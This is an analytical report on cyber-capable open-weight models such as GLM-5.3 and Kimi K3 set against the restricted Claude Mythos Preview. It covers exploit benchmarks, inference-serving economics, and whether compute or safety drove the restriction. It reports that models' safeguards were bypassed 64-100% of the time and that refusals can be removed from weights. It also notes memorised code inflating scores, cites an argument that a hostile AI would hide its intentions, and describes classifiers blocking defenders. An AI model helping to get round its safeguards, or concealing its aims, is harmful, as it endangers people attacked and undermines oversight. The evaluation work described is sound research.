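Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and because evidence that open weights are dangerous supports its policy views. But the findings also make its restriction look short-lived and its technical lead small. Z.ai, which has an interest in making its model attractive, reported scores that are consistent with the findings.

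Government testers agree at least that open-weight models are becoming more capable at cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

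### How the choice of test changes the answer

Irregular, the security firm that had also compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, found a much larger gap than Anthropic did. It tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios, drawn from real incidents, in which an attack must pass through several connected stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It moved between machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. But Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

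Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right comparison, GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by more than eight months at long attacks but by less than five at writing browser exploits.

Two tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave very different results. AISI and CAISI tested the model together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2's 24%. But it did not reach arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

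Kimi K3 could score 32% without a single complete exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. It checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to taking control of it. A model can collect many of the earlier ones without producing a working exploit. The score is useful for tracking improvement, but the number of complete exploits is a better measure of how useful a model would be to an attacker.

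On the company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, in April, so an open-weight developer matched it in a little over three months. On average, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models. It reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for those models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
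|---|---|---|
| Complete V8 exploits (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Long attack scenarios (Irregular) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |
| V8 code execution (UK AISI / CAISI) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Company network (UK AISI / CAISI) | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Comparing rows from different testers is risky. Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 14% of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading models in the government tests reached code execution in 49%. Newer models and different tools could both account for the difference. Still, Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, which would happen less than 1% of the time if it had GLM-5.3's success rate of 12%. Unless the two set-ups differed greatly, GLM-5.3 had a skill that Kimi K3 lacked six weeks earlier.

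Memorized code can also distort these tests. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source programs. Code that the model had rebuilt from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, but this does not help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models. ExploitBench avoids part of the problem by giving every model the patch and asking only for an exploit.

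The open-weight models of August were therefore still clearly behind at attacking a whole network unaided. But GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up, by Anthropic's own count, at turning a browser flaw into a working exploit, the skill that best justified restricting Mythos Preview.

### What people expected, and the "fine" argument

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the predictions that commentators made in April about what would happen if a model like Mythos escaped. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

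Lambert had been sceptical of such warnings but took this one more seriously. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects after the Mythos announcement, he accepted that weaknesses in computer systems were a far more tangible danger than the hypothetical risks people once attributed to GPT-4.

In the weeks before 30 October he went further and argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine". He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if the Mythos weights had come out by accident in April, attacks would have increased, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than causing a sudden break. He considered the prediction of unprecedented harm testable and expected it to be proved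 wrong.

Lambert was right to ask for a testable prediction. The quiet weeks count against the most extreme forecasts, and anyone who expected widespread collapse within days of an open release was wrong.

But the weeks after August are poor evidence of what an open release in April would have done. By the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and other large companies had searched their own products for flaws. An open release in April would have reached attackers before most of that work was done. The difference is limited, though, because maintainers had repaired only a small share of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and the rest remained in September.

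A month is also a short time, since criminals must learn to use a new model, choose victims and carry out the intrusion, and victims may take months to notice. GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview at long attacks. If so, its first month is weaker evidence about an escaped Mythos than Lambert assumed.

### The disclosures of October

In late October, software makers and researchers disclosed many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service that many companies use to store and build their code. People began calling the month "Black October". Lambert also mentions a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were under strain.

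On 30 October he partly revised his view. He largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it and was no expert on cybersecurity. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that some AI safety researchers had been reasonable in describing a new period of instability. He now expected the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense, but he still doubted that public infrastructure would fail.

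His revised position is easier to defend but harder to test. If "fine" allows for an expensive and turbulent transition, many of the people he was answering might agree with him.

The October events do not settle the matter, because disclosing a flaw is not an attack. Researchers who disclose a flaw have usually told the maker, which lets defenders repair it. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are searching harder. The number of newly published serious flaws had already surged in April and May, before Z.ai released either GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, so closed models used by defenders can produce such a surge on their own. Disclosures do endanger people who have not yet installed the repair, but those people are harmed only if somebody uses the flaw.

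Attacks are more direct evidence of harm, but an attack alone does not show which tools the attacker used. Cryptocurrency theft was common long before these models, as Lambert points out, so one more incident at an exchange proves little about AI. He does not connect the Binance incident or the disclosed flaws to GLM-5.3.

The developer of a hosted model has logs and can sometimes match them to an intrusion. A person running downloaded weights leaves no such record with anyone else, so investigators would need something like the attacker's computer, records of the model's output or a confession to trace an attack to open weights. Harm from open-weight models will therefore tend to go uncounted, and the absence of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model.

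There is better evidence that criminals are interested. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions show what people want to try, but not whether they have broken into anything with the model.

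### GLM-5.3 and fixes on their way to users

Experiments can show what attackers could do before any attack is detected. In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit software flaws after a project publishes a fix but before users receive it. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code, where attackers can read it, days or weeks before they release the next version.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the experiment in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since. The model identified the security fixes on its own, chose which flaws to exploit and combined them into an attack that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time.

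Updating promptly would not have protected users, because the attacks worked against the version on their computers before the fix was released. In the head-start condition, this danger builds up before the installation period begins. Even Mozilla's users were exposed in this way, although Mozilla had benefited from early access to Mythos Preview.

The six successes were not fully independent, because each time the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw, which let it escape the part of the browser that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so a later attack would need another way to escape. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to produce a similar attack on Chrome and failed, although a stronger model might succeed.

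Anthropic had run a related experiment with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. These counts are not comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Epoch let the model choose among all the changes since a release. Still, the two experiments show that both a restricted closed model and a downloadable one can turn recent patches into attacks on some of the most carefully maintained software.

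Lambert read Epoch's work as support for his own position. An attacker who has a browser exploit must still bring victims to the malicious page and use what he steals. But building the exploit used to require scarce expertise, whereas criminals have long experience of luring people to web pages. Epoch itself urged software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### The case for open weights

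Organisations that publish and use open models argue that restriction also does damage. In July 2026, more than 70 companies argued for openness in a joint letter. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of capability, which would otherwise belong to a few wealthy organisations. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, itself used GLM-5.2 after closed models had refused to help it.

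The refusal illustrates a weakness in hosted safeguards. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a classifier that blocks attackers will sometimes block legitimate analysis as well. Vetting programmes can restore access, but a defender in the middle of an incident may not have time to go through one. Defenders can use an open-weight model immediately, without anyone's approval.

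AISI lists further benefits. Users can run the model on their own machines, which keeps confidential code in-house, and they can adapt it to a particular task. No provider can alter or retire the model, an advantage illustrated by the June suspension. An open release is dangerous because it is permanent, but that permanence also lets a hospital or a foreign government depend on it.

Buyers who distrust Chinese models have other open-weight options, such as Mistral Large 4 from the French developer Mistral. Because open-weight models come from more than one country, no single government can end their release by regulating its own companies.

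Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that waiting for a hostile superintelligent AI to cause harm before acting would be foolish, because the AI would conceal its intentions until it could win. Criminal hacking is different because people would see it happening and could respond. On this view, open weights might allow billions of dollars of damage, but society would survive and learn from it.

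Waiting for visible harm before restricting releases makes sense for decisions about the next model, and much of the harm from hacking can be repaired. Waiting works less well for the model that causes the harm, because its weights would be on thousands of machines by the time the damage was visible. The only remaining responses would be to repair software, catch criminals and stop later releases. The victims would also be different people from those who benefited.

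The case for open-weight models is strongest where defenders lack alternatives and can act on what they find. Even then, defenders and attackers do not necessarily gain equally. An attacker needs only one working exploit, but a hospital using GLM-5.3 still needs somebody to repair the vulnerabilities the model finds.

### Anthropic's reply and the work of governments

Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues object mainly to the way Z.ai released it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with leading cyber skills, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

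GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set, which supports part of Anthropic's complaint. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an exploit when the task was not described as malicious. Z.ai could have slowed casual misuse by training its model to refuse more, but someone willing to alter the weights could still remove the refusals. Anthropic is therefore comparing two forms of release, and better safety work by Z.ai would have closed only part of the difference.

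Governments have tested these models, but usually after the decision to publish them. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published a summary nine days later (CAISI, 2026). Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the weights were released. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but the results come too late to influence the release.

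The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came sooner. Moonshot released a hosted version on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on the hosted version, but they published their first results on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay created a similar opportunity. If developers routinely hosted a model for some weeks before publishing its weights, independent testers could find a dangerous skill while the developer could still withhold the weights, though the developer would have to be willing to act on the result.

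## What it takes to serve a large model

A developer that keeps its weights private has to produce every answer on hardware it owns or rents. Its serving capacity, the amount of inference it can supply at a given time, limits how many people can use the model, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

### From a prompt to an answer

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, divides inference into two phases. First the chips process all the tokens in the prompt at the same time. Then they generate the answer one token at a time. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs of the model.

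The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation on each run. Engineers call these stored results the KV cache. The cache holds the context of one conversation, so every user needs a separate one.

The weights also have to be in memory while the model runs. The memory they need is

*W* = *P* × *b*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bytes that store each one. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, at two bytes per parameter, needs 26 GB. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut this to 6.5 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy. In the same model, the context of one 8,192-token conversation takes 6.7 GB, so four long conversations need more memory than the weights do. Newer models store context more compactly.

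The arithmetic for each token is about

*C* = 2 × *A*

operations, where *A* is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Many large models consist partly of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. According to The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Price Cut Made Permanent At 75%*, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active. At one byte each, its weights fill 1.6 TB of memory, but a token takes only about 98 billion operations, one thirty-third of what it would take if every parameter were active.

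### Serving many users together

Chips do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch weights from memory. A system serving one user has to fetch the weights it needs again for every token, so its processors are idle most of the time. If 64 users are waiting for their next token, the system can use batching, which means it fetches the weights once and uses them for all 64.

How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on eight Google chips with 128 GB of memory in total. The figures below are theoretical maximums for 8,192-token conversations, assuming the model's context takes up a fifth of its usual space.

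| Users served together | Memory needed | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 GB | 240 | 240 |
| 8 | 37 GB | 1,429 | 179 |
| 64 | 112 GB | 3,757 | 59 |
| 240 | 348 GB (does not fit) | 4,529 | 19 |

With 64 users, the same eight chips produce almost 16 times as much text as with one user, but each user receives text at a quarter of the speed. The gains shrink as more users join because the chips still have to fetch each user's context separately.

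Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, worked out the most economical batch size in an April 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ignoring context, fetching the weights takes as long as the arithmetic when the number of conversations is about

*B* = 300 × *P* / *A*

The factor of 300 is the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed, and it has stayed fairly stable across recent generations of chips. A model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token should therefore serve about 2,400 conversations at once. The cost per token is higher when there are fewer conversations, because fewer users share the cost of fetching the weights. Adding conversations beyond 2,400 makes everyone wait longer and hardly lowers the cost per token.

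Pope compared the system to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. With about 2,000 conversations in each batch, one system generates roughly 128,000 tokens per second. He estimated that serving users without batching could cost a thousand times as much per token.

A developer can also run smaller batches and charge more for the extra speed. Patel mentioned coding services that charge six times the normal price for answers that arrive 2.5 times as fast. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a simplified model of the trade-off and finds that generating tokens at the highest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as generating them at the lowest cost.

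The cost of a token therefore depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites work in which batch size changed the energy per token several-fold, and the lengths of prompts and answers changed it even more. An outsider can't calculate the cost of serving a model from its size alone.

### How many users a fleet can serve

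The number of users a developer can serve is

*U* = *T* × *s* / *d*

where *T* is the number of tokens its hardware could generate in a day, *s* is the share of that capacity it can actually use, and *d* is the number of tokens each user wants per day. The usable share is below 100% because machines fail, demand drops at night, and the developer has to keep some capacity free for busy hours.

A hypothetical fleet of 100 racks, each generating 100,000 tokens per second, would produce 864 billion tokens a day if it ran constantly. If half of that is usable, the developer can supply 432 billion. The table compares a model served at this rate with one that needs five times as much chip time per token. It leaves out prompt processing.

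| Tokens each user wants per day | Users served, original model | Users served, model five times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 21.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 200,000 | 2.16 million | 432,000 |
| 2 million | 216,000 | 43,200 |

To serve the more compute-intensive model to all 2.16 million users in the middle row, the developer would have to either use 500 racks or cut each user's allowance from 200,000 tokens to 40,000. If the model also generates twice as many tokens for each task, the developer can serve only half as many users.

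Demand per user matters as much as the cost of the model. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions might use several thousand tokens a day, while a programmer who leaves AI agents working for hours might use millions. A developer can therefore run short of capacity without gaining any customers if its existing customers start giving the model longer tasks.

### Why the largest models need linked chips

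A very large model does not fit on one chip, so its developer must divide it among many. In a model with experts, different chips hold different experts, and any chip may need to send data to any other for each token. Pope explained that the connections inside a rack are typically about eight times as fast as those between racks. Chips that share the fast connections form a linked group, and models run best when all the experts in a layer are in the same group.

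Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, uses this constraint in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* to estimate the largest model developers can serve each year. He estimates about 10 trillion parameters for 2026 and treats Claude Mythos 5 as a probable example. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so any figure for either is a guess.

Nesov starts from the computing a developer could have spent on training, which he puts at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. He assumes that the best use of the budget is 120 tokens of text per active parameter, which gives

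6 × *A* × 120*A* = 1.3 × 10²⁷

and so *A* is about 1.3 trillion. If the model uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, it has about 10 trillion in total. Because *A* is squared, an error in the training budget has a reduced effect on the answer. With half the budget, the model would have about 7 trillion parameters. But Nesov also had to guess the share of parameters that are active, and an error there carries over in full.

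Ten trillion parameters take up 5 TB of memory at half a byte per parameter. The memory figures below come from *Musings on reported cost of compute* (2025).

| Linked group | Memory | Space that 5 TB of weights would take |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip Nvidia server | 0.64 to 1.44 TB | 3.5 to 8 whole servers |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra rack | 6 TB | 83% |
| Nvidia GB200 or GB300 rack | 14 to 20 TB | 25% to 36% |
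| Google TPUv7 pod | 49 TB | 10% |

A developer with only eight-chip servers could still run the model by putting some of its layers on each server and passing every token through the servers in sequence. Pope told Patel that this completely solves the problem of fitting the weights into memory. Generating each token would still be slow, because the servers have to work on it one after another. On Nesov's figures for Nvidia's B200 chips, the servers would take a total of 78 milliseconds to fetch 5 TB of weights in turn, while a rack of 72 such chips, all fetching at once, would take 9 milliseconds.

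Nesov assumes that developers use a technique that produces about three tokens each time the model runs. Even with this technique, the chain of servers could give each user at most 38 tokens per second, and delays between servers would reduce that further. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates about 65 per second. Nesov concludes that a model too big for the available linked groups must be slow and expensive. Customers willing to wait for its output could still use it.

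If Mythos Preview is as large as Nesov's estimate, the cost of serving it would have depended heavily on which machines Anthropic could get. According to *Musings on reported cost of compute*, the company was using Trainium racks in October 2025, which would have had little room left for users' context. It expected about a gigawatt of computing with Google's much larger TPUv7 pods during 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million of these chips, mainly for training but also for inference. A delay of some months could therefore have made the model much cheaper to serve.

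This argument is uncertain for two reasons besides the guess about size. Nvidia racks large enough for such a model already existed, and Nesov himself calculates that a 10-trillion-parameter model fits in a single GB200 rack. Engineers can also spread a model's experts over many small servers, as DeepSeek does, although Nesov doubts that this works well for the very largest models. The argument makes a hardware motive for delay plausible, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic had one.

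### Three meanings of "not enough compute"

When a developer says it lacks the computing to offer a model widely, it may mean any of three things.

A developer may not have enough hardware to meet demand. If two million people each want 200,000 tokens a day from the costlier model in the example above, and the developer has only 100 racks, it can serve fewer than a quarter of them. Serving the rest would require new hardware or a more efficient model.

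The developer may also have enough hardware but use it for something else. Suppose it owns 500 racks, of which 400 run older products or train the next model. The shortage then reflects the developer's priorities, and the developer could serve everyone within days by giving up those other uses.

Finally, the model may cost more to run than most people would pay. If each rack has 72 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, a figure Erdil uses for an older chip, the original model in the example costs $0.80 per million tokens. Serving someone who uses 200,000 tokens a day would then cost the developer $4.80 a month on the original model and $24 on the costlier one, which is more than a $20 subscription brings in. The developer could buy more racks, but it would still lose money on every such subscriber.

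These cases overlap in practice. Nearly every leading developer trains new models and runs several products, so a developer that says it has no capacity usually means it has none it is willing to move from other uses. To tell which case applies, outsiders would need to know how much hardware the developer has, what else runs on it and what customers would pay. Companies rarely publish all of this.

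### Rationing without a safety claim

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was "out of GPUs", the processors that run its models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, 2025). Altman said OpenAI would add tens of thousands the following week and then open the model to the $20 Plus plan. The company had planned to launch on both plans at once, according to TechSpot (2025).

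Altman's explanation concerned only hardware. He called the model "giant" and "expensive", and OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. The input price was 30 times that of GPT-4o, an earlier model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*. OpenAI was short of chips for a mass launch, and its price would discourage most heavy use. It presumably could have taken chips from its other products, but that would have worsened service for existing customers.

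OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, but Nesov suspects that the model had about 7 trillion parameters and came out before OpenAI had racks that suited it. He calculates that a model of that size could not exceed 44 tokens per second on eight-chip servers, and that if GPT-4.5 was faster, it may have been smaller.

OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, although *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Six days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who heads its core products, called demand "unprecedented" and warned that the company might have to pause new subscriptions to its most expensive plan. It had paused them by 11 September. *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions* (Business Today) notes that people could still use Astra through cheaper plans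 or OpenAI's programming interface.

OpenAI closed that plan to new subscribers because its users put the most load on the system. The plan allows 20 times as much use as Plus, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI stoppar nya Pro-kunder efter GPT-6-rusningen*. If Plus still cost $20, the plan was only 10 times the price, so a subscriber who used the full allowance took up twice as much capacity per dollar as a Plus subscriber who did the same. Existing subscribers could renew, but anyone who cancelled could not return until the pause ended.

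Moonshot AI also stopped taking new subscribers to Kimi K3 within four days of releasing the hosted version in July. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes this to surging demand and a shortage of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights a week later, so it was not trying to keep the capability from anyone.

DeepSeek has rationed access mainly by price. At its launch in April 2026, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the company's smaller Flash model. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei supplied more chips in the second half of the year, and in May it made a 75% discount permanent, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*.

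In August DeepSeek raised prices instead. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) lists the new rates. A million tokens of output, previously 6 yuan at any hour, now cost 27 yuan during the Chinese working day and 13.50 yuan at other times. The lower price gives customers a reason to move work that can wait into the quiet hours. Moving that work raises *s*, the usable share in the capacity formula, so DeepSeek can serve more people with the same chips.

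Other developers have limited how much each customer can use. Fortune reported in April 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed rate limits to manage demand, and that Chinese developers had withdrawn unlimited subscriptions. A rate limit reduces *d*, the number of tokens each user can use. It affects people who run agents all day far more than people who ask occasional questions.

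A developer can limit access to a faster version of a model without limiting access to the model itself. OpenAI's Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens per second, more than 11 times the standard rate. According to *Inside AI's need for speed*, OpenAI offered it only to selected customers and put everyone else on a waiting list. A developer might describe a safety restriction in the same terms, but anyone could already use this model at normal speed.

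OpenAI restricted Astra both to conserve computing capacity and to control dangerous capabilities, and the two restrictions affected different people. In September, it paused new $200 subscriptions for everyone, regardless of intended use, while cheaper ways to use the model stayed open. Its limits on Astra's cyber capabilities apply to particular kinds of work, however much the customer pays. In April, Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview from everyone outside a small group, so its motive is much harder to infer from the form of the restriction.

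## Safety or shortage of computing: why access to Claude Mythos Preview was limited

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it cited the danger of cyberattacks. Some observers suspected the real reason was that it lacked the hardware to serve the model to everyone. A month later, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation had grown louder as people across the industry began discussing Claude's reliability problems. According to Lee, Anthropic maintained that safety had been its only motive.

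The two explanations are compatible, because a model can be both too dangerous to sell widely and too expensive to run widely. Evidence for one therefore does not refute the other. The important question is how Anthropic would have acted if only one of them had been true.

### A test for the real reason

A shortage of computing was the real reason for limiting access if Anthropic would have opened access to the same dangerous model in April, given as much hardware as it wanted. Safety was the real reason if Anthropic would have opened access to a model that needed just as much computing power and did ordinary work just as well, but was no better than earlier models at breaking into computers.

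| Explanation | With ample computing | With a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | Still limited | General release |
| Shortage alone | General release | Still limited |
| Either reason was enough | Still limited | Still limited |
| Only both together were enough | General release | General release |

If either reason alone was enough to keep the model off the market, neither passes the test, because the other would have kept it off anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a shop closes on a public holiday when its only employee is also ill, either reason would have been enough to close it, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real one. The last row covers a company that would accept some danger for a large profit, or a small profit on a harmless model, but would not launch a dangerous model that earns little.

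Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in two ways. It kept the model off general sale, and it chose by name the organisations that could use it. A shortage of chips could explain why the model was not on general sale, but it does not obviously explain why Anthropic chose the users itself. By contrast, when OpenAI ran short of chips in 2025, it sold GPT-4.5 at a very high price to anyone on its most expensive plan.

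### The evidence for a shortage

The best evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic's own draft announcement, which leaked by accident in March. In it, Anthropic described Mythos as a large, compute-intensive model that was very expensive to serve and would be very expensive for customers to use. According to The Information, Anthropic also wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

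That line comes close to answering the counterfactual question. Anthropic set a condition for general release that had nothing to do with attackers, so even a harmless Mythos would have had to wait. The company also wrote the line before anyone had accused it of hiding a capacity problem. But it was a draft, and Anthropic might have changed its mind before April. The line is also more about cost than a lack of machines, and a company can still sell a model that is expensive to run by charging a high price.

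Nolan reported at the time that Anthropic also gave its security reason in the same draft, which was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic therefore did not invent the safety argument in April to cover up a shortage. But its later claim that safety was the only motive is hard to reconcile with a draft that contained both reasons.

Anthropic was short of computing in general that spring. Its annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at the current rate, was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion after February and more than $30 billion in early April. In a June interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year. Growth at that rate, about 1.8-fold per quarter, would have taken annualised revenue from $9 billion to $16 billion by the end of March, but it reached nearly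 twice that.

Amodei denied having bought too little computing "by any reasonable standard". Revenue had more than tripled in one quarter, a pace equivalent to about 80-fold growth in a year. A company that bought hardware for 80-fold growth and then grew only tenfold would have eight times as much as it needed. In February he had told an interviewer that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company, according to Fortune (2026). His defence of the purchasing decision is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that demand exceeded the company's plan.

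The Information reported that Claude was available less reliably because server capacity was not keeping up with demand, and Anthropic was limiting how much its customers could use. The Financial Times also linked a wider release of Mythos to Anthropic's ability to serve it reliably. Anthropic was already struggling to run its existing models, so it had an obvious reason not to launch a more expensive one to everybody.

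### OpenAI's memo

On 8 April, the day after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI claimed it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. It forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

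If those estimates are right, Anthropic's computing capacity would grow two- to threefold during 2026, less than its revenue had already grown in about three months. Revenue can grow faster than computing capacity if a developer raises prices, makes its models more efficient or moves chips from training to serving, but a gap that large would be difficult to close quickly.

The estimates come from a competitor that was trying to justify its own spending to investors. The memo also adds no independent evidence about Mythos. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested in his newsletter Stratechery that a shortage of computing might have influenced the limited release.

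Anthropic referred reporters to an earlier statement from its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom. That agreement would supply about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026), so it could not have helped anyone use Mythos in April.

Thompson, whose theory OpenAI had cited, later became more sympathetic to Anthropic. After trying Fable 5 in June, he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he could accept that the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws and that the cautious roll-out had been justified. Even if the caution was justified, Anthropic may also have lacked the hardware to offer wider access.

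### The evidence for safety

In the system card, Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for limiting access, which supports the safety explanation. This is Anthropic's own account of its motive, so it is no more independent than OpenAI's memo. But work by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI confirmed that the danger was real.

A real danger makes a safety motive believable but doesn't prove that it was decisive. The way Anthropic admitted users is better evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that access was by invitation and only for defensive security work. Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to conserve computing.

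Amodei made the danger argument again on 5 May, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase. He said that Mythos had found tens of thousands of flaws and that Anthropic had not announced many of them because only a small fraction had been fixed. He guessed that other US developers were one to three months behind and Chinese developers perhaps six to twelve (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber*).

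If Amodei believed this, the restriction was expensive, because Anthropic declined to sell Mythos during the few months, at most, when nobody else could match it. But how much revenue it gave up depends on whether it had spare computing capacity, which is disputed. If it had none, running Mythos for new customers would have taken computing time from customers of its older models, and Anthropic lost much less by waiting.

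### The White House objection and Amodei's reply

In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies and organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access to Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. They feared that more users would leave less capacity for the government, whose National Security Agency was using the model.

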